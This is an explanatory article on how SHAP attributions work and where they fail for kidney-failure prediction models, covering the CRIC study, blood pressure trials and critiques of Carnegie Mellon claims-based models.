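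The results are exact in that they involve no sampling error, but whether they measure the right quantity depends on how the algorithm fills in unknown features. In the third row of the table, it gives high creatinine a weight of 40%, its share among all visits. Patients with high urine protein are more likely than others to have high creatinine, so the true average for them would be higher. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) uses a similar small tree to prove that the algorithm does not compute the conditional average that Lundberg and colleagues intended.

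The original algorithm can also give different explanations for identical predictions. Suppose a third of the low-creatinine visits have high urine protein. A tree that splits on urine protein first could then give every patient the same risk as before, but the attributions for the same patient would change from 24 and 14 to 19.5 and 18.5.

A later variant avoids this by filling in unknown features with values from a background dataset of real patients. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that this variant's results depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. In the example, the variant gives 22 points to creatinine and 16 to urine protein for both trees. By 2023 it had become the software's default, with a recommended background of 100 to 1,000 cases. The original version's results can differ substantially from these values even when features are only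 weakly correlated. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.3, *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) found that the original version's error was systematic, so more data would not remove it. A published SHAP chart for a tree model is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the variant and the background data.

### Findings in CRIC

Lundberg and colleagues also introduced SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from the effect of its combinations with other features. In the small tree, having both high values adds 60 − 40 − 30 + 22 = 12 points beyond the two separate effects. The method assigns six of these points to each feature, so creatinine's 24 points consist of 18 from its own effect and six from the combination.

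In the CRIC model, a high white cell count, a common sign of inflammation, added more to the predicted risk when blood urea nitrogen was also high. Blood urea nitrogen measures urea, a waste product of protein that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. One possible explanation is that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function in people whose kidneys already work poorly. But steroids, which doctors prescribe for some inflammatory kidney diseases, can raise both the white cell count and urea, so the interaction may partly reflect which patients have those diseases. We can't tell these explanations apart from the interaction value, because the model would use the pattern the same way in either case.

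In a plot of systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) against its attribution, the attributed risk rose at around 125 mmHg. This threshold is tempting as a treatment target, and trials of blood pressure control offer a way to check it.

The researchers then looked for the main directions in which the attributions varied across visits. Each visit had 333 attributions, all in the same units. Two directions stood out, one dominated by blood creatinine and the other by protein in the urine. Two patients could have the same high risk for different reasons, one because their kidneys filter poorly and the other because their kidneys leak protein. This agrees with KDIGO's separate grades for filtration and albuminuria, which is reassuring about the model but would not have surprised a kidney specialist.

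It is somewhat uncertain how well the model would do with new patients, because the same person's visits may be in both the training set and the test set. The paper describes dividing the data by samples, and each sample is a visit. CRIC supplied about 2.7 visits per participant. If the researchers assigned visits at random, with 64% going to training, then for any test visit from a patient with three visits, there was an 87% chance that at least one of the patient's other two visits was in the training set.

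A flexible model with 333 features might then partly memorise individual patients instead of learning about the disease. The attributions would still be faithful to that model. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the creatinine and urine protein directions, since decades of other research support them. The interaction with white cells is more likely to be an artefact, because a few people with several visits each could account for much of it. Each dot on the blood pressure plot is also a visit, so there are fewer independent patients around 125 mmHg than dots.

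### Creatinine, urea and shared credit

Creatinine and urea usually rise together when the kidneys filter less, so a model can often omit one of them. Suppose a model uses only creatinine, with a weight of 1. Both tests are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For a patient who is 2 standard deviations above the mean on both tests, the model's output is 2, compared with an average output of 0.

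Interventional SHAP fills in unknown features with values from the whole reference population. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values from people who match the patient on the known features. If only urea is known, the interventional version expects an average creatinine of 0, whereas the conditional version expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6:

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 0 | 0 |
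| Output with urea known | 0 | 1.6 |
| Output with creatinine known | 2 | 2 |
| Output with both known | 2 | 2 |
| **Attribution of creatinine** | **2** | **1.2** |
| **Attribution of urea** | **0** | **0.8** |

In the conditional column, urea adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after creatinine, for an average of 0.8. Creatinine adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after urea, for an average of 1.2.

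The interventional result shows that the prediction would stay the same if someone changed only the urea value in the record. A doctor needs to know this if the laboratory corrects a urea result. "Interventional" refers to changing a number in the software, not to treating the patient.

The conditional result measures how much information the urea value gives about the model's output, including indirectly through creatinine. This can also be useful, because an auditor may want to know that a model's output is closely tied to a feature the model never uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender discriminates through a proxy such as the applicant's neighbourhood.

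Researchers disagree about whether the interventional or the conditional version should be the norm. As Sarpong and Commey describe the dispute, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose because the conditional one mixes up association and causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of values that never occur. If the two tests follow a normal distribution, only about one in 260 patients with creatinine 2 standard deviations high has urea at or below the average. In the interventional calculation, half of the artificial patients with that creatinine have urea that low. This is harmless if the model ignores urea. But a boosted model that uses both tests has learned from almost no such patients, and its outputs for them still affect the attributions.

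Some methods are designed to avoid the choice. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the interventional calculation but limits it to realistic combinations of values. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each attribution into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from the relationships between features.

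The credit also depends on how the researchers trained the model. If a different training method had given creatinine and urea weights of 0.5 each, this patient's prediction would still be 2, but interventional SHAP would give each test a credit of 1. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in gene expression data. Conditional values identified more of the truly relevant genes than interventional values did when the model used only a few genes from a correlated group, but interventional values also did well when the model spread its weight across the group.

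With boosted trees, the choice between two similar tests can even depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated (collinear), no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, with every pair ranked. If two features are interchangeable in the data, equally good models will rank them in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between models. In 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, the SHAP rankings of some features were unstable under retraining. They recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is still uncertain.

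Resampling patients while keeping the model fixed would not detect this kind of instability. A simpler remedy in a clinic is to credit related tests as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate attributions can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and that grouped attributions can succeed. In the example, creatinine and urea together receive 2 under either version of SHAP. A doctor who sees one figure for "blood tests of kidney function" loses little of practical value.

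### Causal Shapley values

Neither version distinguishes a cause from a symptom. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes filling in the unknown features with the values they would take if someone changed the known ones in the real world. This requires a causal diagram, which the researchers have to supply. An earlier proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, uses conditional averages but reveals causes before their effects. Returning to two tests with a correlation of 0.8, of which the model uses only one, the credit that the unused test receives would be:

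| How the tests are related | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unused test's value drives the used one | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| The used test's value drives the unused one | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Something else drives both | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Creatinine and urea belong in the last row because reduced filtration raises both. Changing a patient's urea would not change their creatinine, so the causal version assigns urea no credit.

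Blood pressure is harder to place in a causal graph because high blood pressure damages the kidneys and damaged kidneys raise blood pressure. At a single visit, the arrow could point either way, and the causal attribution of systolic pressure would depend heavily on which direction the researchers chose.

Even with the right diagram, causal Shapley values describe effects on the model's prediction, which may not match effects on the patient. The antibiotic trimethoprim raises blood creatinine by blocking its release into the urine, without lowering the filtration rate. In a model that relies on creatinine, the drug could receive a large causal attribution for kidney failure even though the rise in creatinine reflects no kidney damage.

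### Impossibility results

Knowing which version of SHAP a study used doesn't settle what a doctor can learn about the model from a single attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only a patient's attributions can work out how the prediction would respond to a change in one feature. They considered methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Linearity means that, in a model without interactions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's part of the model.

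Suppose two models use systolic pressure as their only feature. Both predict a risk of 20% at a pressure of 140, and both average 12% over the reference population. Completeness requires that both attribute +8 percentage points to blood pressure. In one model, the risk rises steadily with pressure, while in the other it peaks at 135 and is falling by 140. Entering a slightly lower pressure would therefore reduce the first model's prediction and increase the second's, even though their attributions are identical.

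Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any patient and any feature if the class of possible models is rich enough. They treat the reader's task as a test between two descriptions of the model, such as "rising here" and "falling here". For any rule based only on the attributions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where specificity and sensitivity are the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers when the first and the second description are true. Tossing a coin does as well. The proof changes the model far from the patient, which can produce any attribution while leaving predictions for similar patients untouched.

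This is a worst-case result, and the problem could be milder in an ordinary model. It does not apply to linear models, such as the Kidney Failure Risk Equation on its log-hazard scale. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, in a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether SHAP could be used to determine which way to change a feature or whether the model was sensitive to it. In almost all of these experiments, SHAP did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

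Their alternative is to run the model again with changed inputs. Guaranteeing an answer for ten features at once, without knowing much about the model, might take around 20,000 runs, but a doctor's question is usually much narrower. For example, changing systolic pressure from 135 to 120 takes one extra run and gives the exact change in the prediction. This method has the same weakness as interventional SHAP if the new combination of values is unrealistic.

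The theorem assumes a class of models that includes continuous piecewise linear functions. The predictions of tree models change in steps, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the CRIC model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) address trees in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model could behave on other patients that the prediction alone doesn't rule out. Interventional SHAP values are uninformative by this definition if a tree can have any depth. They depend only on the model's overall average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the patient. A deep enough tree can make any predictions for a finite sample of other people without changing that average or those outputs.

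Limiting a tree's depth makes its SHAP values informative, because a tree with $K$ levels has at most $2^K$ leaves and cannot change its predictions in one place without affecting them elsewhere. This helps less with boosted trees because, although each tree is shallow, writing 500 trees of depth 4 as a single tree could take up to 2,000 levels. Even an informative explanation can leave the doctor's question unanswered.

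*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that SHAP values are informative if they come with a guarantee of local stability, meaning that they change little among similar patients. One of its examples plots a patient's attribution for age alongside those of the 50 most similar patients. The closer together these attributions are, the better the patient's own value indicates how the model treats similar people. Stability alone isn't enough for a model with interactions, where even a plot of many patients' values can mislead.

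The CRIC blood pressure finding is stronger evidence than a single attribution because it comes from a plot of many visits. It is reasonable evidence that the model generally predicted higher risk for patients with a systolic pressure above about 125, but much weaker evidence of what the model would predict for a particular patient whose pressure fell from 130 to 120.

### Blood pressure trials

Even if the model's predicted risk does rise at 125 mmHg, lowering a patient's blood pressure below that level might not protect their kidneys, because patients above it may have more advanced or treatment-resistant disease. Lundberg and colleagues discussed the finding alongside two trials, MDRD and SPRINT. Such trials assign patients to blood pressure targets at random, which tends to balance disease severity between the groups.

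The Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study (MDRD) tested almost the same threshold. Its tight target was a mean arterial pressure of 92 mmHg or less, which *Tight Blood Pressure Control in Chronic Kidney Disease* equates to about 125/75. The study had two parts, one with 585 patients with a GFR of 25 to 55 and one with 255 patients with a GFR of 13 to 24. Over 2.2 years, the tight target did not improve the main kidney outcome in either part. *Management of Hypertension in Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that kidney function did decline more slowly under the tight target in patients losing more than 1 g of protein a day in their urine.

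The African American Study of Kidney Disease and Hypertension (AASK), which followed 1,094 patients without diabetes for at least three years, had a similar result. Progression was slower under tight blood pressure control only in patients who had substantial protein in their urine at the start. However, in the REIN-2 trial, which enrolled only patients with more than 1 g of urine protein a day, adding a second drug to lower blood pressure further brought no additional kidney benefit.

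The Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT) compared a systolic target below 120 with one below 140. About 28% of its participants had CKD. *FimAsartaN proTeinuriA SusTaIned reduCtion in comparison with losartan* notes that the lower target did not improve their kidney outcomes. But SPRINT excluded people with diabetes or heavy protein loss, so it left out many of the patients most likely to benefit.

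The evidence for the lower target in SPRINT comes from other outcomes. *Intensive blood pressure lowering* gives hazard ratios for the participants with CKD of 0.81 for cardiovascular events (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.05) and 0.72 for death from any cause (0.53 to 0.99). A hazard ratio below 1 favours the lower target. The interval for cardiovascular events includes 1, but the effect did not differ significantly from that in participants without CKD. In a pooled analysis of 18 trials with 15,924 CKD patients, described in the same review, more intensive treatment reduced deaths by 14%. Most of those patients had stage 3 CKD, and the trials used different targets, so the analysis can't identify the best one.

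Later evidence on kidney outcomes is more favourable but still uncertain. *Effects of Intensive Systolic Blood Pressure Control on Kidney Outcomes* combined SPRINT with comparable participants from ACCORD-BP, a trial in people with diabetes. Among 2,724 participants with CKD, the lower blood pressure target roughly halved the risk of kidney failure (hazard ratio 0.46). The confidence interval (0.22 to 0.97) only just excludes no effect, and the researchers carried out the analysis after the trials ended. Intensive treatment also reduced albuminuria but made a fall of 30% or more in eGFR more common.

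KDIGO now recommends a systolic target below 120 for people with CKD. *High-resistance inspiratory muscle strength training* traces this to SPRINT and to two pooled analyses, one showing fewer deaths and the other a delay in dialysis or transplantation. The CRIC model predicts only kidney failure, while much of the trial evidence concerns heart disease and death, so the model's rise at 125 is not independent support for the target. For a patient with little protein in the urine, the main reasons to aim below 120 are to protect the heart and prolong life, which the CRIC attributions do not measure.

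The rise in eGFR losses also makes it hard to use the model to judge treatment. A treatment that causes an early fall in eGFR, as SGLT2 inhibitors can, could raise the predicted risk of kidney failure even if it was protecting the kidneys.

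## Explanations built from insurance claims and clinic records

Research staff examined the CRIC participants on a schedule, so most of the features in that model were measurements. Ordinary health systems mainly hold bills, the diagnosis codes doctors enter to support them, and the results of whatever tests doctors ordered. Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University used such records to predict kidney failure and explained the predictions with SHAP. *Towards Interpretable End-Stage Renal Disease (ESRD) Prediction* (Li, Al-Sayouri and Padman, 2024) used insurance claims alone. *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction* (Li and Padman, 2025) combined the claims with records from a kidney clinic.

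*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found an explicit explanation method in only 16 of 169 CKD studies and cautioned that using SHAP does not in itself show that explanations are clinically meaningful or stable. The Carnegie Mellon studies contain enough detail to check both for individual patients.

### Cohorts and observation windows

*Enhancing End Stage Renal Disease Outcome Prediction* (Li and Padman, 2024), a preprint of the second study, identifies the insurer as Highmark, which serves Pennsylvania, Delaware and West Virginia. The claims run from 2009 to 2018. After removing duplicates, records without a CKD diagnosis and claims with negative costs, the researchers had 5,317,178 claims from 7,129 patients. Of these patients, 5,518 had a code for stage 3, the older name for grade G3.

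The observation window starts at a patient's first stage 3 code and lasts 6, 12, 18, 24 or 30 months. The features come only from this window. The researchers kept patients whose records covered the whole window and excluded anyone who reached kidney failure during it. They defined progressors as patients who reached kidney failure at some point afterwards.

The second study also required records from a nephrology practice in the Pittsburgh area. With a 24-month window, this left 1,422 patients, of whom 86 (6%) progressed from stage 3 to kidney failure, in an average of 4.82 years.

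This design limits how doctors can use and interpret the predictions. A doctor can use a 24-month model only once two years have passed since the first stage 3 code, and the patients who deteriorated fastest are not in the data. Neither study sets a time horizon for the outcome. A patient who entered stage 3 in 2015 had at most two years of follow-up after the window, so some patients labelled non-progressors may have reached kidney failure after the data ended. The output is therefore not a two-year or five-year risk, and a doctor cannot compare it with KDIGO's thresholds.

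The claims features are counts and costs for different types of claim, including inpatient, outpatient, pharmacy and professional claims (bills for doctors' services). The first study added age, sex, emergency visits, days spent in stage 3, and yes-or-no features for stage 4, stage 5 and other diagnoses. The second added race, body mass index and blood tests, including eGFR, haemoglobin and calcium. It left out urine ACR because too few patients had results.

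### Results

The researchers compared logistic regression and two kinds of tree model, random forests and XGBoost, with several neural networks. A random forest averages many separately grown trees, and XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees. The best neural network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a running memory forward. Its input was the patient's history in three-month intervals, eight of them for a 24-month window. The AUROCs for that window were:

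| Model | First study, claims | Second study, claims | Second study, clinic records | Second study, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| LSTM | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

With both data sources, the LSTM also had a higher AUPRC than XGBoost (0.61 against 0.51) and a slightly higher F1 score (0.65 against 0.61). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

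These figures are less certain than two decimal places suggest. If the test set held a fifth of the patients, it had about 17 progressors, and the standard error of an AUROC of 0.93 would be about 0.04. Adding clinic records to claims raised the LSTM's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.93, a gain well within that margin. Li and Padman also used test set results to choose the best window. The highest of their 120 results, from eight models, three data sources and five windows, is probably somewhat too high. The LSTM's AUROC was the same with 18 months of data as with the 24 months they chose.

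The simpler models may have done worse than they should have. Progressors had an average eGFR of 17.2, compared with 22.8 for the others. If eGFR is roughly normally distributed in each group, these averages and their standard deviations imply that eGFR alone would have an AUROC of about 0.76. Logistic regression with all the features reached 0.75. Either the researchers fitted it poorly or the published averages don't describe its input data. The LSTM may therefore have outperformed the simpler models partly because they were weak baselines. Neither study compares its models with the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, whose standard form requires an ACR.

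### Explaining a different model from the best one

In both studies, the researchers explained a tree model, although the LSTM had the highest AUROC. Li and colleagues applied SHAP to a random forest that used an 18-month window and had an AUROC of 0.74. In the second study, Li and Padman say the explanations come from "our best ESRD prediction model", but they explained XGBoost, which was the best of the simpler models.

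The LSTM wrongly ranks 7% of pairs made up of a patient whose disease progressed and one whose disease did not, and XGBoost wrongly ranks 15%. The two models therefore disagree about which patient is at higher risk in at least 8% of pairs, and for those pairs an explanation of XGBoost's ranking would explain the opposite of what the LSTM predicted.

XGBoost and the LSTM also receive different information. XGBoost's features include summaries of the whole window, such as the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of a patient's claims. The LSTM receives the intervals in order, so it can distinguish a patient whose bills are rising from one whose bills are falling. If the LSTM is more accurate because of this timing information, an explanation of XGBoost will leave that information out.

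The LSTM's errors suggest that timing matters. Of the progressors it identified, 36% had a stage 5 code in months 18 to 21, compared with 6% of those it missed. In the last three months, the shares were 37% and 49%, not a significant difference. Many of the missed patients had only just received the code. Li and Padman suggest that these patients "crashed" into dialysis after a sudden loss of kidney function.

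This error analysis probably makes the LSTM look better than it is. Its 16 missed progressors and 17 false alarms among all 1,422 patients give an F1 score of 0.81, well above the reported 0.65, likely because the analysis includes patients from the training set. The tables also contain at least one mistake, an average of 3,831.83 for a stage 4 feature that can only be 0 or 1. The same number appears elsewhere as an average outpatient cost.

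Even two tree models can produce different explanations from the same data. In the first study, the random forest's three most important features were days in stage 3, age and a stage 4 code. XGBoost's were a stage 4 code, days in stage 3 and a stage 5 code. With a 24-month window, their AUROCs differed by only 0.02. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several types of model and check the results with medical experts. The two tree models resemble each other more than either resembles an LSTM, so there is little reason to expect a tree model's explanation to fit the LSTM.

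A clinic could avoid the mismatch by using XGBoost for both prediction and explanation, though XGBoost is less accurate. It could also apply a sampling version of SHAP to the LSTM, which takes more computation but is feasible for a cohort of this size. Later work on the same patients instead used networks with attention weights.

### Five patients

Both studies illustrate SHAP with force plots, charts in which red bars show features that raise a patient's predicted risk and blue bars show features that lower it. The first study shows three men of similar age, Patients A, B and C. The second shows Patients X and Y, who both had a stage 5 code and were correctly predicted to progress. The table compares the effects described in the papers with the differences between patients who progressed and other patients in each study's cohort.

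| Patient | Feature | Described effect on risk | Progressors compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No stage 4 code | Lowers | Stage 4 code: 43% and 12% |
| A | 540 days in stage 3 | Lowers | 543 and 677 days |
| A | Professional claims, "3.53" | Unclear | 105 and 87 claims |
| B | 317 days in stage 3 | Raises | 543 and 677 days |
| B | Stage 4 code | Raises | 43% and 12% |
| B | Secondary hyperparathyroidism | Raises | 33% and 18% |
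| C | 4 days in stage 3 | Raises | 543 and 677 days |
| C | Stage 4 code | Raises | 43% and 12% |
| C | Stage 5 code | Raises | 5% and 1% |
| X | Stage 5 code | Raises | 49% and 21% |
| X | Many drug claims | Raises | 120 and 109 pharmacy claims |
| X | Higher eGFR | Lowers | 17.2 and 22.8 |
| Y | Younger age | Lowers | 69.1 and 72.0 years |
| Y | Low outpatient costs | Lowers | $9,354 and $8,554 |
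| Y | Lower minimum eGFR | Lowers | 17.2 and 22.8 |

For Patients A, B and C, every clearly described effect agrees with the cohort and makes medical sense. For example, failing kidneys can cause secondary hyperparathyroidism, an overactivity of the parathyroid glands.

But several of these effects reflect the same fact. Li and colleagues count days in stage 3 from the start of the window until it ends or the patient receives a stage 4 or 5 code. Patient A's count of 540 days covers the full 18 months, which means only that he had no such code. SHAP divides the credit between the two features, so a reader may mistake them for two separate reassuring signs. A calculation that fills in features independently would also test the model on impossible patients, such as one with a stage 4 code and a full 540 days in stage 3.

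Patient C's recorded four days in stage 3 probably don't reflect how his disease progressed, because CKD doesn't normally pass through a whole stage that quickly. He may already have had advanced disease when he entered the insurer's records, or two doctors may have staged him differently in the same week. The model can still use the number, but an explanation citing "a very short duration in stage 3" would mislead his doctor about how fast he was deteriorating.

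Patient A's professional claims are harder to interpret. Their value is 3.53, which cannot be a count, so it must be on another scale. He had roughly 330 claims if the value is in standard deviations above the average, or about 34, well below average, if it is a natural logarithm. The paper lists the feature after one that lowers his risk, which could mean that this one lowers it too, but the sentence could also be listing his most influential features in either direction. The colour of the bar shows which reading is right. A blue bar for 330 claims would go against the pattern in the cohort, where progressors had more claims.

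The second study mislabels two features. It describes Patient X as having many outpatient claims, but the feature is n_claims_DR_min, which the preprint's key defines as the minimum number of drug-related claims. For Patient Y, it describes net_exp_O_min as inpatient claims, although the key defines it as the minimum cost of outpatient claims. A doctor might respond differently to a patient with many prescriptions than to one with many hospital visits.

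Patient Y's other two effects are the most puzzling. Li and Padman write that younger age and lower minimum eGFR values partly explain Patient Y's "lower risk contribution", but both should raise the risk. Progressors were younger than other patients, and the Kidney Failure Risk Equation also gives younger patients a higher risk when their test results are the same.

The phrase may be a slip, or may mean that these features added less risk than they did for Patient X. Again, the colours of the bars would settle this. If they are blue, the model may really behave this way for some patients. The stage 5 code already provides much of the information in a low eGFR, and with only 86 progressors, the trees could easily have fitted noise in the rest. Selection could also contribute, because the researchers dropped everyone who reached kidney failure during the window. A patient who stayed in the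 cohort with a very low eGFR had therefore managed without dialysis for some time, perhaps by choosing conservative care.

The predicted probabilities in these plots need correction too. Before training the models in the second study, Li and Padman used SMOTE, which creates artificial progressors by blending the records of similar real ones. If this made the number of progressors equal to the number of non-progressors, it multiplied the odds of progression in the training data by about 15. A patient with a true risk of 6% could then receive a prediction of about 50%.

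The cohort figures are open to doubt. The two papers report the same average costs, to the dollar, for pharmacy, inpatient, outpatient and professional claims, for both progressors and other patients, even though their cohorts differed. Progressors made up about 13% of patients in the first study's table and 6% in the second's. Some rows in the second table may have been carried over from the first, in which case the second table does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

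### Proteinuria, heart failure and rhythm disorders

In both studies, 13% of patients who progressed had a code for proteinuria (protein in the urine), compared with 17% of other patients. A kidney specialist would expect the reverse. In the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, a tenfold higher urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio (ACR) multiplies the hazard of kidney failure by 2.8.

Chance could explain the small difference. If progressors in the second study had proteinuria codes as often as everyone else, about 15 of the 86 would have one, and 11 did. But chance is unlikely to explain the lack of a strong link in the expected direction. A more likely reason is that the code is a poor measure of protein in the urine.

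The researchers counted only two codes as proteinuria, 791.0 in the older coding system and R80.9 ("proteinuria, unspecified") in the newer one. Persistent proteinuria has a separate code, R80.1, which they did not include. Under US coding rules, doctors also should not code a symptom separately when it is a routine part of a diagnosed disease. A patient with diabetic kidney disease may therefore have heavy protein loss and no proteinuria code. Diabetes was more common in progressors (73% against 59%), so this rule would hide more proteinuria in that group.

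Proteinuria is nevertheless among XGBoost's 30 most important features. If the model learned the pattern in the cohort table, the proteinuria code would receive a negative attribution for patients who have it. That attribution would accurately describe the model, but a doctor who took it as good news about a patient's kidneys would be badly misled.

Heart and artery diseases show a similar reversal. In the first study, progressors were less likely than other patients to have codes for heart failure (5% against 11%), atherosclerosis (6% against 14%), stroke (1% against 3%) and heart rhythm or conduction disorders (5% against 16%). The second study reports the same gap for rhythm and conduction disorders, although its text says they were more common in progressors. Chance does not plausibly explain that gap, because about 14 of the 86 progressors would have the code at the rate seen in other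 patients, and only four did. For heart failure, the second study's difference was small (7% against 9%) and could easily be due to chance.

Much of this pattern probably reflects deaths before kidney failure rather than any protective effect of heart failure on the kidneys. All four conditions can shorten life, and a patient who dies after the window without reaching kidney failure counts as a non-progressor. The researchers could not check this explanation because they had no data to confirm deaths. Other studies treat death as a separate outcome, including *Predicting End-Stage Renal Disease and Mortality in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which was done in Taipei. Age may also contribute, because progressors were about three years younger and rhythm disorders become more common with age. Coding habits could matter too, if doctors treating advanced kidney disease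 filled the available lines on a claim with kidney complications.

### Stage 5 codes and bills

The most important feature in the second study's XGBoost model was a stage 5 code. Li and Padman note that this agrees with the medical literature and expert opinion. The agreement is reassuring, but a nephrologist learns very little from it. In the US coding system, stage 5 comes immediately before end-stage renal disease, and a doctor has to recognise that a patient has reached stage 5 before entering the code. A nephrologist would want to know which stage 5 patients will need dialysis within months and which will remain stable for years. Patients X and Y both had the code, so only their other features could help answer this, and the labels and directions of those features are doubtful.

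The stage 5 code is also a weaker sign of coming kidney failure than its name suggests. In the cohort table, 42 of the 319 patients with the code (13%) went on to kidney failure, compared with 4% of those without it. The original Kidney Failure Risk Equation gives a 65-year-old man with an ACR of 300 mg/g and an eGFR of 12, well within grade G5, a five-year risk of about 85%. Short follow-up, deaths and conservative care could account for part of the difference. Some patients may also have received the code during a temporary illness or by mistake.

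The laboratory results suggest errors in the other direction. The non-progressors' average eGFR was 22.8, which falls in grade G4, but at most 43% of them had a stage 4 or 5 code. If eGFR was roughly normally distributed, about 90% of them would have been below 30. The mismatch may arise because the average was calculated from each patient's lowest reading, which a doctor might reasonably disregard when staging the disease.

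Surprisingly, eGFR itself isn't among the 30 features in the preprint's key to the importance plot. The stage 5 code may have received most of the importance that would otherwise go to eGFR, as can happen when two blood tests are correlated. A reader of the plot could conclude that filtration rate hardly matters, even though the top feature is a rough measure of it.

Patients whose disease progressed averaged 28 outpatient claims and 105 professional claims, compared with 22 and 87 for other patients. The two groups' ranges overlap so much that the number of outpatient claims alone would predict progression with an AUROC of about 0.57. In the second study, none of the differences in total cost was statistically significant.

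A doctor who is worried about a patient schedules more visits and orders more tests, so the number of insurance claims partly reflects the doctor's concern. The count helps an insurer that has no laboratory results find members who should see a specialist. It is much less useful to the nephrologist who scheduled the visits. Cancelling some of those visits would lower the predicted risk without helping the patient, because the claims themselves do not harm the kidneys. A count can also mean something different after a clinic starts billing two services together, even if patients receive the same care.

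An LSTM using only claims reached 0.92, which is surprising given how weak the individual features are. Sequences of codes and visits may be much more informative than totals, or information about the outcome may have leaked into the features. Li and Padman report variable delays between clinical events and their claims, especially for dialysis and transplants. If the first kidney failure code arrived late, the window could contain visits for dialysis that had already begun. This could affect only patients who progressed soon after the window, and patients who progressed did so almost three years after it on average, so leakage is unlikely to explain the whole result.

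### Race and the eGFR equations

The 2009 equation for eGFR, which was the US standard until 2021, multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Critics objected that the adjustment had no biological basis and could delay care by making Black patients' kidneys appear healthier. In 2021, a working group of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that does not use race.

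For a 65-year-old man with a blood creatinine of 2.4 mg/dl, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 31.6 if he is Black and 27.3 if he is not. The 2021 equation gives 29.2 in both cases. The Black patient therefore moves from grade G3b to G4, while the other patient's result improves slightly but stays in G4. Changing the equation can therefore alter a patient's features, stage and eligibility for a study that starts at stage 3.

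Li and Padman ran their analysis with both equations. With the new one, incorrect predictions fell from 33 to 28, but the error rate barely changed, from 2.32% to 2.28%. These rates imply that the cohort shrank from 1,422 patients to about 1,228, presumably because the new equation changed who qualified. At the old error rate, the smaller cohort would have had about 28.5 errors, roughly half an error more than with the new equation.

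Only seven patients were misclassified under both equations. Li and Padman take this as evidence that the equations capture different aspects of kidney function. However, neural networks start training from random values, so retraining one can change its predictions for borderline patients even when the data stay the same. Li and Padman mention this variation as a reason for not using cross-validation. To separate the effect of the equation from the effect of the random starting values, they would need to train several networks with each equation on the same patients.

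The results by race are even less certain. The number of progressors the model missed fell from four to one among African American patients but rose from two to four among White patients and from 10 to 12 in the "Other" group, so the total rose from 16 to 17. These figures also conflict with the cohort table, which lists only four progressors in the "Other" group, so the model could not have missed 10 of them.

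Li and Padman warn that these numbers are "clearly too small for robust insights". They nevertheless state in their abstract that the 2021 equation reduced racial bias, particularly for African American patients, and the university's announcement, *CMU Research Uses AI to Better Predict Kidney Failure*, lists smaller health gaps among the approach's benefits. The warning is more reliable, because the claim about African American patients is based on three people.

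In the cohort, 12 of the 72 African American patients progressed (17%), compared with 70 of the 1,312 White patients (5%). The paper gives the progression rate for African Americans as 14.0%, but that figure is their share of all patients who progressed. Removing race from the eGFR equation would not necessarily remove it from the predictions, because the second study also lists ethnicity as a separate feature. If a model used that feature, SHAP could assign part of a Black patient's predicted risk to race, but it would not show whether the difference came from later referral, poorer access to treatment, inherited risk or something else.

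## Attention models on the same 1,422 patients

In the Carnegie Mellon studies of claims and clinic records, an LSTM was the most accurate model, but the researchers explained a tree model instead. In 2025, members of the same group studied the 1,422 patients again, 86 of whom progressed to kidney failure, using neural networks designed to produce explanations along with their predictions. These networks contain attention weights, which are numbers that set how much each part of the input counts in the next calculation. The network calculates new weights for each patient, so they may appear to show what mattered for that patient.

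### RETAIN's two levels of attention

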